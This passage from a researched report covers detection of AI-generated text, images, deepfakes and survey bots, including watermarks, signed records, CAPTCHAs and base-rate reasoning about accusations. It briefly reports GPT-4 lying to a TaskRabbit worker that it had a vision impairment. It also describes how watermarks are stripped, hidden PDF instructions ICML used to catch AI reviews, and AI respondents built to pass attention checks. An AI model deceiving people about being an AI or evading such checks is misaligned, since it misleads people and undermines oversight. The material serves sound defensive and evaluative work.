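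Delay was a weaker clue. The median time to complete a gesture was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions and 3.6 or 4.0 seconds with a swap, depending on the program. A slow connection could easily hide a difference that small. The complete system missed 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions, or 11%, which is a high false rejection rate for a bank.

Software can also issue a challenge without asking the caller to move. In *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing*, Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022) displayed a pattern on the caller's screen and looked for its reflection in the caller's eyes, though they tested this mostly in simulation. The method in *Shaking the Fake* makes the caller's phone vibrate and checks whether the picture shakes to match. It was more than 95% accurate in under five seconds, but it was tested against 2024 face-swapping software and does not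 help if the caller uses a computer.

An employee who calls back on a number they already had doesn't need to judge whether the person on screen is real, because the fraudster does not control who answers. Calling the lawyer's number given in the email to the New York bank would have reached the fraudsters. The evidence for calling back comes from cases rather than experiments, so it gives no success rate. At Arup, contact with headquarters exposed the fraud immediately, but it came a week too late. Confidentiality clauses like the one in New York make employees less likely to call back because they give them a reason not to ask anyone.

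A shared secret works on a similar principle and is quicker, but it must be impossible for a fraudster to find. The bachelor party used to identify the real person in Wellyanto and colleagues' game would not qualify, because it was also in the AI's message archive. A word that two people agree on face to face and never write down is safer.

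## Watermarks, signed records and challenges that prove origin

A secret word exposes a cloned caller because it doesn't depend on how the caller looks or sounds. Proofs of origin apply the same idea more widely. A company can hide a mark in its AI output, a camera can sign its photographs, and a website can ask visitors to prove that they are people. These checks still work when imitation improves, but a mark or signature helps only if someone adds it and nobody removes it.

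### A secret rule for choosing words

A language model often has several good candidates for the next token, and a watermark uses that freedom. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that works like this for each new token:

1. Turn the previous token into a number and use it to start a random number generator.
2. Use the generator to split the vocabulary into a "green" list of favoured tokens, which holds a share γ of the total, and a "red" list of the rest.
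3. Add a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities and select a token as usual.

With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives "Obama" a 99% probability after "Barack" and "Obama" is red, that probability falls to 93% at worst. The rule therefore mostly affects choices where several words would do.

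The detector does not need the language model. It needs only the secret rule, with which it can rebuild every green list from the text itself and count the green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the rule will use green tokens about γ of the time. If a text of T tokens contains g green ones, the detector computes how far that is above the expected number, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

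Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. Unmarked text would contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07, so z = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2. About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high by chance, a false positive rate of 0.001%.

This rate is calculated from the rule rather than from a sample of human writing, so a limited vocabulary should not put a non-native writer at greater risk, as it did with detectors based on perplexity. But repetition can make the calculation wrong. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name 40 times gains 40 green tokens from a single chance assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

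They tested the method on 200-token passages from a small 2022 model, with a threshold of z = 4. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the missed passages were ones where the model had few likely next words, typically because it was reproducing text from its training data.

Changing a few words does not remove the watermark from a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a text of 1,000 green tokens in which an attacker who knows the rule changes 200. Each change can create at most two red tokens, the new one and the one after it. In the worst case, 600 green tokens remain and the z-score is about 6.3.

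### SynthID-Text and the watermarks now in use

Kirchenbauer's method slightly changes how often the model uses each word. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains how Google's SynthID-Text can avoid this. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a value. The candidates then compete in a knockout tournament, in which the higher value wins each match. To check a text, the detector recomputes the values of its tokens and averages them.

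A simplified version with one match shows where the signal comes from. Let the key give every word a value of 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the two candidates are different words, the winner has a 1 three times in four, because it has a 0 only when both do. If both draws produce the same word, the chance is still one in two. So for marked text:

average value = 0.5 + 0.25 × (chance that the two candidates differ)

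With two equally likely words, the candidates differ half the time and the average is 0.625. If the model gives one word a 99% probability, they differ about 2% of the time and the average is 0.505, almost the same as for unmarked text. The key is equally likely to favour either word in a match, so over many contexts each word appears as often as it would without the mark.

Google has marked Gemini's text this way since 2024. OpenAI also had a text watermark that year but did not release it, partly because evading it was "trivial", according to The Decoder (2024). European law has since given AI companies a new reason to watermark text. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text everywhere, because the company had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. In October, OpenAI began marking ChatGPT's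 text in the EU with its own method, textGrain. According to OpenAI, textGrain prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities that average out to the model's original ones, then uses the key to select a set for each token.

Measured detection rates are modest. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 39% of watermarked prose at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. If the strength of the evidence had grown with the square root of length, it would have caught about 72% at 400 tokens. Some answers probably leave the model so little choice of words that extra length hardly helps. On code, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.57, and more than a quarter of the samples were identical with and without the watermark.

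In OpenAI's own tests of textGrain, also at a 1% false positive rate, detection rates ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. The company can strengthen the mark in languages where it is weak.

Detectors that don't need a watermark, such as Pangram and GPTZero, do better than watermark detection on plain AI prose, at least on the somewhat longer passages in Epoch AI's test. A watermark is more useful where those detectors struggle, such as when a model imitates a particular author, because the watermark's key still influences word choice. The deployed watermarks may also work better than Nemecek and colleagues found, because they used a simple average, while Google also supplies a trained detector.

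The people with the most reason to check a text's origin usually cannot. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and similar institutions that study provenance, so a teacher with a suspicious essay would not qualify. In August, Anthropic promised a detection service but gave no launch date.

### Rewriting, editing and open-weight models

Text watermarks survive copying and light editing. According to Nemecek and colleagues, paraphrasing with a second model greatly weakens the watermark and translation destroys it. A translation by Claude carries a new watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose all the words. If Claude only corrects a person's grammar, there may be too few new words for the detector to find the watermark. The detector can therefore show that Claude was probably involved, but it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily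 edited.

Watermarks are easier to avoid with open-weight models. The software that selects each token adds the watermark, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can use software that doesn't. Researchers have trained models to reproduce a watermark from their weights alone, but the developer has to choose to do this, and older models already on people's computers stay unmarked. A student could also have an open-weight model paraphrase Claude's answer. Watermarks therefore work best for finding AI text whose origin the user hasn't tried to hide.

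### Checking a company's watermark from outside

Anthropic says its watermark does not affect quality and carries no information about the user. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on two models and found that it changed prose no more than a new random seed did. It lowered the share of working programs by 3.1 percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on Claude because Anthropic has not released matched answers with and without the mark. The privacy claim is even harder to check, because a company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text by finding which key matches its watermark, without adding anything to the text. Nemecek and colleagues say an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic does this, but they do not suggest that it does.

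In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested whether Claude's text is watermarked at all. The audit had models write out a number and then name one of four fruits. Under a watermark, the preceding tokens affect each choice, so changing the number should change which fruit the model prefers. A published version of this test detected no watermark in ten set-ups on Claude Fable, which Anthropic said was marked.

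One possible reason is that SynthID-Text stops adding its watermark when a sequence of tokens repeats. If the software counts the prompt as already seen, a number copied from the prompt carries no watermark, and that number is where the test looks for one. Desyatirikov confirmed on an open model that this would make the test miss the watermark, but did not confirm that Claude works this way.

In a redesigned test, the preferred fruit's probability varied by up to 57 percentage points between numbers on Fable, but by only 7 and 12 points on two older Claude models then listed as unmarked. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than others. This broke a condition set in advance, so the result counted as inconclusive. An unmarked open model also produced a shift of 59 points. The best evidence came after Anthropic had listed the older models as marked.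 One of them then showed a shift as large as Fable's, without refusing any requests. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, though an expert needed months to reach that conclusion.

### Marks in pictures and sound

Google adds its image watermark after the image is generated, unlike its text watermark. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes an encoder that adds an invisible signal to the image and a decoder that looks for it. Because the encoder works on finished images, it can mark the output of any generator. OpenAI has put Google's mark on its images since May 2026 and on its audio since July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). But because the encoder is a separate program, someone who runs an open-weight image generator at home can skip it.

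OpenAI says these marks can survive screenshots and moderate cropping, but heavy cropping, compression or added noise may make them undetectable. Its audio checker works best on clips of 10 to 60 seconds.

A mark does not prove that a picture is fake. OpenAI's checker reports that one of the company's tools processed the file, but not how much of the picture the tool made. Someone could have ChatGPT brighten a genuine news photograph, then cite the mark as "proof" that the event never happened.

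### What a signed record proves

A signed record is attached to a file as metadata, separate from the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news organisations and AI companies. Its records, called Content Credentials, can list the camera that took a picture, the software that edited it or the AI system that generated it.

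The camera or program computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It puts the hash in the record and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate links to the signer. The check fails if somebody has changed the picture or the record. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a successful check returns the issuer (OpenAI), the model, the time of generation and the word "trusted". The checker finds no SynthID mark in the same example, so either signal can be present without the other.

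The signer is normally the company behind the camera or software, and it vouches only for what its product did. If somebody photographed a deepfake on a computer screen, the camera would still give the photo a valid signature. The record would correctly show when the photo was taken and with which camera, but not whether the scene on the screen was real.

Records also get lost easily. A screenshot contains only the pixels, and changing the file format, resizing a picture or uploading it to a website can remove the metadata. Anyone who wants to deceive people can also delete it. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, regularly checks images on the web. Its *C2PA content credentials* reports that only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a C2PA record in mid-2026.

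So few pictures carry records that a missing one is almost no evidence of a picture's origin. Even if a third of AI pictures kept a readable record of being AI-made and no photograph ever had one, finding no such record would lower the probability that a picture is AI-made only from 50% to 40%.

### Audits of labels and detectors

Social media sites could read these signals and show users a label. The news site Indicator tested whether they do by posting AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. In October 2025 the sites correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best with 55%, while TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta often failed to label output from their own generators.

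When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items, every site except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

Some labels went missing because companies record AI origin in different places. IPTC found that Meta's generator uses an older metadata field, which Instagram reads but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently do not. OpenAI and Google use C2PA records instead. Both audits also used generators from large companies that had promised to mark their output, so deceptive material made with other tools would presumably get fewer labels.

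In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for the public detectors that new laws in California and the EU require. Seven of 13 companies seemed to have none. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator. This task is much easier than general image detection, because a company's detector only has to find a mark that the company itself added.

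### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to design them so that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI. The rule doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the European Commission says companies should interpret this exception narrowly. Under Article 50, a company could not lawfully offer an unsuspecting public the kind of chatbot that passed the Turing test by posing as a 19-year-old.

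Providers must also mark synthetic text, audio, images and video in a form that software can read and detect. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest if the text has had no human review or editorial control. They must also tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives spelling and grammar correction as an example of editing exempt from marking.

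A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the substance of these duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output. That deadline has passed, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems.

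About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code of practice by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). The code doesn't require watermarks in computer code or in text shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words. That cut-off is sensible because the signal is so weak in short text, but it leaves most chat messages and product reviews unmarked.

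The Act requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. IPTC points out that no existing technique meets all four criteria. Someone with an unknown file has to try each company's detector in turn. Companies may also have little desire to do more than the law requires. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice*, a 2025 study, notes that providers often want their customers to be able to make content that shows no sign of being AI-generated.

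### CAPTCHAs and proof of personhood

A website cannot rely on a spammer's program to identify itself, so many sites make visitors prove that they are human. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues set out the theory of the CAPTCHA in 2003. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The judge is a program, which must set and mark a puzzle that other programs cannot solve. Distorted letters worked well because the program had a record of the letters it had drawn, while other software of the time struggled to read them. Von Ahn and colleagues saw a benefit even if a CAPTCHA was broken, because anyone who wrote a program to solve it would have advanced AI.

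In 2014 Google reported that its software could read the hardest distorted text in CAPTCHAs with 99.8% accuracy. Sites had begun asking visitors to pick out traffic lights or buses in photographs instead, but in 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich used a retrained object-recognition program to solve every such challenge they met in Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Attackers can succeed with far lower accuracy, because a program that solves one puzzle in ten will get in after ten attempts on average, unless the site limits attempts.

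Attackers can also pay people to solve the puzzles. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, an experimenter helped the model ask a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

Many sites now judge visitors by their behaviour. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, introduced in 2018, usually shows no puzzle. It scores visitors from 0 to 1 based on how they use the site, and the site decides which scores to block. This turns the challenge back into a detector, with the usual trade-off between false positives and misses. People who block cookies or use privacy tools provide less evidence that they are ordinary visitors, so they may face more checks. An AI agent working in its owner's browser, with the owner's cookies and history, may look like an ordinary visitor.

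Proof-of-personhood schemes check that someone is human once, at enrolment. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, photographs a person's irises to check that they have not enrolled before, then issues a digital credential. The holder can later use a cryptographic proof to show a website that they are one of the enrolled people without revealing which one. The main privacy risk comes at enrolment, when people have to trust the operator with a biometric that they cannot change if it leaks. Kenya suspended World's enrolment in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in 2024. Schemes based on government identity documents avoid the iris scan but exclude people without papers and give the issuing state more power over who can take part online. Both kinds of credential limit how many accounts one person can open, but the holder can still sell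 the credential or let a chatbot write every message.

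## From an error rate to a decision about one person or file

Most essays, reviews and recordings carry no watermark or signed record, so teachers, editors and judges often have to decide from only a detector's score or their own impression. A false positive rate of 1% means that the detector flags one human text in a hundred. It doesn't mean that 99% of accusations are right, because that also depends on how many of the texts checked are AI-written.

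### One detector in two classes

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI essays and flags 1% of human ones, and a university runs it on 1,000 essays:

| AI essays among the 1,000 | AI essays caught | Honest writers accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | about 10 | 48% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases. But when AI essays are rare, so many writers are honest that the 1% of them it wrongly flags outnumber the cheats it catches.

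Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to reuse:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that an essay is AI-written before anyone runs the detector. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.90/0.01 = 90. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, the prior odds are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to 10 to 1, a 91% probability that the essay is AI-written. If ten are AI-written, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to about 0.91 to 1, or 48%.

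A university rarely knows its base rate. Not knowing it matters little if AI use is common, since a flag from this detector means a 96% chance of AI at a base rate of 22.5% and 99% at 48%. But the chance falls to 83% at a base rate of 5% and to 48% at 1%. Evidence about the individual also changes the prior odds, with an invented reference raising them and a saved history of drafts lowering them.

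### Setting the threshold by the cost of each mistake

Someone who considers a false accusation 20 times as bad as a missed cheat should accuse only when the odds of AI use are better than 20 to 1, or about 95%. In general:

required likelihood ratio = (cost of a false accusation / cost of a miss) / prior odds

If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, the odds are 9 to 1 against any one essay being AI-written. To raise them to 20 to 1 in favor, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 20 × 9 = 180, so a ratio of 90 is not enough.

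The likelihood ratio of 90 is an average over all flagged essays. Under the bell-curve model, an essay that barely crosses the threshold has a ratio of about 6.6, and in the class with 100 AI essays it is more likely to be human than AI. To accuse students in that class only when the ratio is at least 180, the university would have to raise the threshold, and the detector would then catch about 64% of AI essays and flag about 0.06% of human ones. In the class with ten AI essays, the threshold should be stricter still because cheating is rarer. The required ratio is 1,980, and the detector would catch only 38% of AI essays.

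A lower threshold makes sense if a flag leads only to a friendly conversation or a second reading, because a mistake then does less harm. But the conversation has to be a real check, and the student should not have to disprove the score.

A detector's score can't replace this calculation. *Who Writes What* (2025) lists false positive rates on the RAID benchmark when every text scoring above 0.5 is labeled AI. Binoculars flagged none of the human texts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23%, and GLTR, an older method that uses word probabilities, flagged 99%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut Fast-DetectGPT's rate to 1.7%. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance that the text is AI, and users need to set the threshold using human texts like the ones they will check.

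### Why a second detector may add little

If two detectors each have a likelihood ratio of 90 and make unrelated mistakes, their joint ratio is 8,100. In the class with ten AI essays, 99% of the essays that both flagged would then be AI-written. But suppose that, of the essays the first detector flagged, the second flags 95% of the AI ones and 30% of the human ones. It then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and the AI-written share of the flagged essays rises from 48% with one detector to 74% with both.

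Evidence on how often detectors share mistakes is mixed. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Binoculars and an open version of Pangram on 1.77 million English web pages that people had written. Both detectors flagged 5,278 pages as AI, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But on AI text, the two tended to miss the same items, and two detectors from Pangram's developer shared even more of their misses.

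Earlier detectors shared many more false positives on the TOEFL essays by Chinese students. In Weixin Liang and colleagues' 2023 test, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. Their average false positive rate was about 61%, so if their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged only about three of the same essays (0.61⁷ × 91). The essays' simple vocabulary probably caused the shared errors. So two detectors whose errors are independent across millions of web pages may still both wrongly flag one student, because both respond to the same writing habit.

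### When a published rate does not carry over

A small rise in the false positive rate makes a positive result much weaker evidence. If the rate is 5% instead of 1% among a new group of writers, the likelihood ratio drops from 90 to 18. In the class with 100 AI essays, only 67% of accusations would then be right.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that the problem exists even within one university, because the assessor seldom knows how a particular student writes without AI. An average error rate does not show the higher risk to students whose natural prose resembles a model's. Using a bound like Sadasivan's, Garland shows that any detector that judges a single text and catches a useful share of AI work must falsely accuse people at a rate that depends on how closely their writing resembles a model's. The best classifiers' low error rates suggest that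 few writers are at much risk.

Newer models can also make a published rate obsolete. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, by Saha, Juneja and colleagues, tested detectors on peer reviews. Fast-DetectGPT caught nearly all the reviews written entirely by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but only about 70% of those written by a mostly newer set of models given more varied prompts. Pangram and GPTZero still caught at least 95% of that second set.

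All these rates change again when a person writes the text and a model polishes it. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero labelled about 3% of reviews polished this way "AI". At a conference with 75,000 such reviews, all within the rules, that would mean about 2,250 false accusations. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found much higher rates for lightly edited abstracts, 64–80% for Pangram and 38–49% for GPTZero. It counted every score above 0.5 as AI, while Saha and colleagues counted only the verdict "AI". GPTZero labelled most of their polished reviews "mixed", so this difference in counting probably explains part of the gap.

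### Students accused on a score

In January 2026 a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student it had punished for using AI on a history essay. Steptoe's *AI and plagiarism in higher education* reports that Turnitin's detector had given the essay a score of 100%, and that Newby lost a misconduct hearing and an internal appeal before suing. The violation report did not explain how the software reached its score, according to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*. The judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" (Rutgers Bloustein School, *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student*, 2026).

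Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text that the software classifies as AI-written, so a score of 100% doesn't mean the software is certain. The ruling concerned the basis for one university's decision and did not set an acceptable error rate for detectors.

Other students have also disputed accusations of using AI. A final-year student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for allegedly AI-generated work (Wallace, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, 2026). A student who sued Yale in February 2025 over an exam that the university had run through a detector alleged that the software was biased (Crowell, *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia*, 2025). A University of Michigan student claims that anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder contributed to a writing style that looked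 like AI (GovTech, *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*). The last two are allegations, and students who clear their names attract more attention than those who confess, so these cases can't show how often accusations are wrong.

ABC News reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals. Some may have been dismissed only because the evidence was too weak, so that quarter is neither the false positive rate nor the share of referred students who were innocent. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025, and Curtin University, also in Australia, switched it off from January 2026. At the University at Buffalo, more than 1,100 people signed a petition to disable the detector, according to GradPilot's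 *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026).

Professional writers face similar accusations. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, describes writers who say that editors' detection tools wrongly flagged their submissions. For them, as for students, a saved history of drafts is better evidence than a second detector's result, because it doesn't depend on the style that triggered the first detector.

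### Three conferences, three rules of evidence

Machine-learning conferences now receive tens of thousands of papers and reviews, and in 2026 three of the largest handled suspected AI text in very different ways.

Pangram claimed that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues think this figure is too high. In their test, Pangram labelled as "AI" more than 90% of the reviews in which a model had expanded a person's own points and judgements. ICLR's organisers ran two detectors and told area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, only about reviews that both labelled entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated the flag as one sign of poor quality, so a falsely flagged reviewer faced some extra scrutiny but no automatic penalty.

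The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in each paper's PDF telling a language model to include two phrases in its review, rather than using a general detector (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). Software picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. The organisers calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging even one review by anyone who had agreed not to use AI was 0.0001. A person also checked every flag. The organisers found 795 violations and rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible.

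This trap catches only people who give the PDF to a model and copy out the answer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Pangram classified only 52% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, which suggests even wider use, though this is a share of reviews rather than reviewers. ICML accepted many misses in return for almost no false accusations, which is sensible when the penalty is losing a paper.

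The position-paper track at NeurIPS, another large conference, relied much more on detector scores. NeurIPS (2026) divided each paper into passages of about 100 words and had Pangram classify each one. The organisers rejected a paper if Pangram flagged at least 90% of its passages, or at least 80% if there was other evidence against an author, such as another rejected submission. In all, they rejected 178 papers outright. For another 123, they asked the authors to prove that they had followed the rules.

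The organisers had checked the method on 159 papers from another conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or higher. That is reassuring, although a method with a false-positive rate of nearly 2% could still make no errors in a sample that size. Long papers also give a detector many passages to judge, so if it wrongly flagged 3% of polished passages and these errors were independent, it would almost never flag most of one paper. But Saha and colleagues warn that an author's style may cause the same mistake throughout a paper.

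Using other evidence to lower the threshold fits Bayes' rule, but the way the organisers used AI declarations is questionable. They rejected papers scoring only 50% if the authors had declared no AI use or made no declaration. An honest author whom Pangram wrongly flagged would declare no AI use, which would make rejection more likely.

### AI respondents in surveys

A company or campaign that runs an online survey also has to decide which answers came from people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent built to keep a consistent persona, remember its answers and type with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks and declined 97.7% of tasks meant to expose superhuman ability, such as reciting the US Constitution. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed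 which candidate led in seven national polls from the final week of the 2024 presidential election.

This shows what a fake respondent could do once inside a survey, but not how many there are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks devices and past behaviour. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the code. One co-author works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it.

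In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested for AI agents among respondents on seven platforms. They first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and discarded the tests that people often failed or AI agents easily passed. The five remaining tests included typing patterns and hidden instructions. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of these five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

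These results show the base-rate effect in real data. If the tests catch every AI agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people on every platform, about 40% of the flagged respondents on Prolific are human, compared with about 4% on Mechanical Turk. The share of respondents flagged on Prolific doesn't differ significantly from the share flagged among people tested in person, so nearly all of those flagged on Prolific could be human. An agent whose designer knew the tests in advance evaded all four that it tried to evade, but it cost $6.23 to run in a survey that paid $1.

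Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that an earlier study funded by Prolific found likely AI answers in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and in 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't verify Prolific's detection tool. A low average also doesn't protect a researcher whose survey is targeted. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a 2025 survey that received 32 responses in three weeks. In the fourth week the total rose to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

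### Disputed recordings and the liar's dividend

Courts have to guard against both fake evidence and false claims that real evidence is fake. In September 2025, California judge Victoria Kolakowski dismissed the housing case Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. Two years earlier, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were genuine because so many deepfakes of him existed. The judge in that case rejected the argument, which would have let any famous person disown a recording.

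The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of falsely claiming that a real recording is fake the "liar's dividend". As convincing fakes become common, the prior odds that a recording is fake rise, so a false denial becomes more believable. In September 2025, US President Donald Trump said a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his press office had apparently confirmed that it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might blame AI.

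A detector's failure to flag a file is often only weak evidence that the file is real. The leading commercial image detector in Deepfake-Eval-2024 missed 29% of fakes, so a clean result from it multiplies the odds that a picture is real by at most 1/0.29, or about 3.4. If the picture was equally likely to be real or fake before the test, a clean result raises the probability that it is real to at most about 78%.

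In five survey experiments published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real political scandal, and some then read a made-up statement in which the politician dismissed the story as fake. These denials increased support for the politician more than an apology or silence did when participants had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had seen a video. The experiments predate current video generators, so denying a video may be more effective now.

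In two experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos and did not help them spot fakes.

A court can make it harder to dismiss genuine recordings as fake by requiring evidence from the person who makes that claim. In 2025, the committee that drafts evidence rules for US federal courts held a proposal to do this in reserve. A party challenging a recording would first have to present enough evidence to support a reasonable finding that AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely genuine than not.
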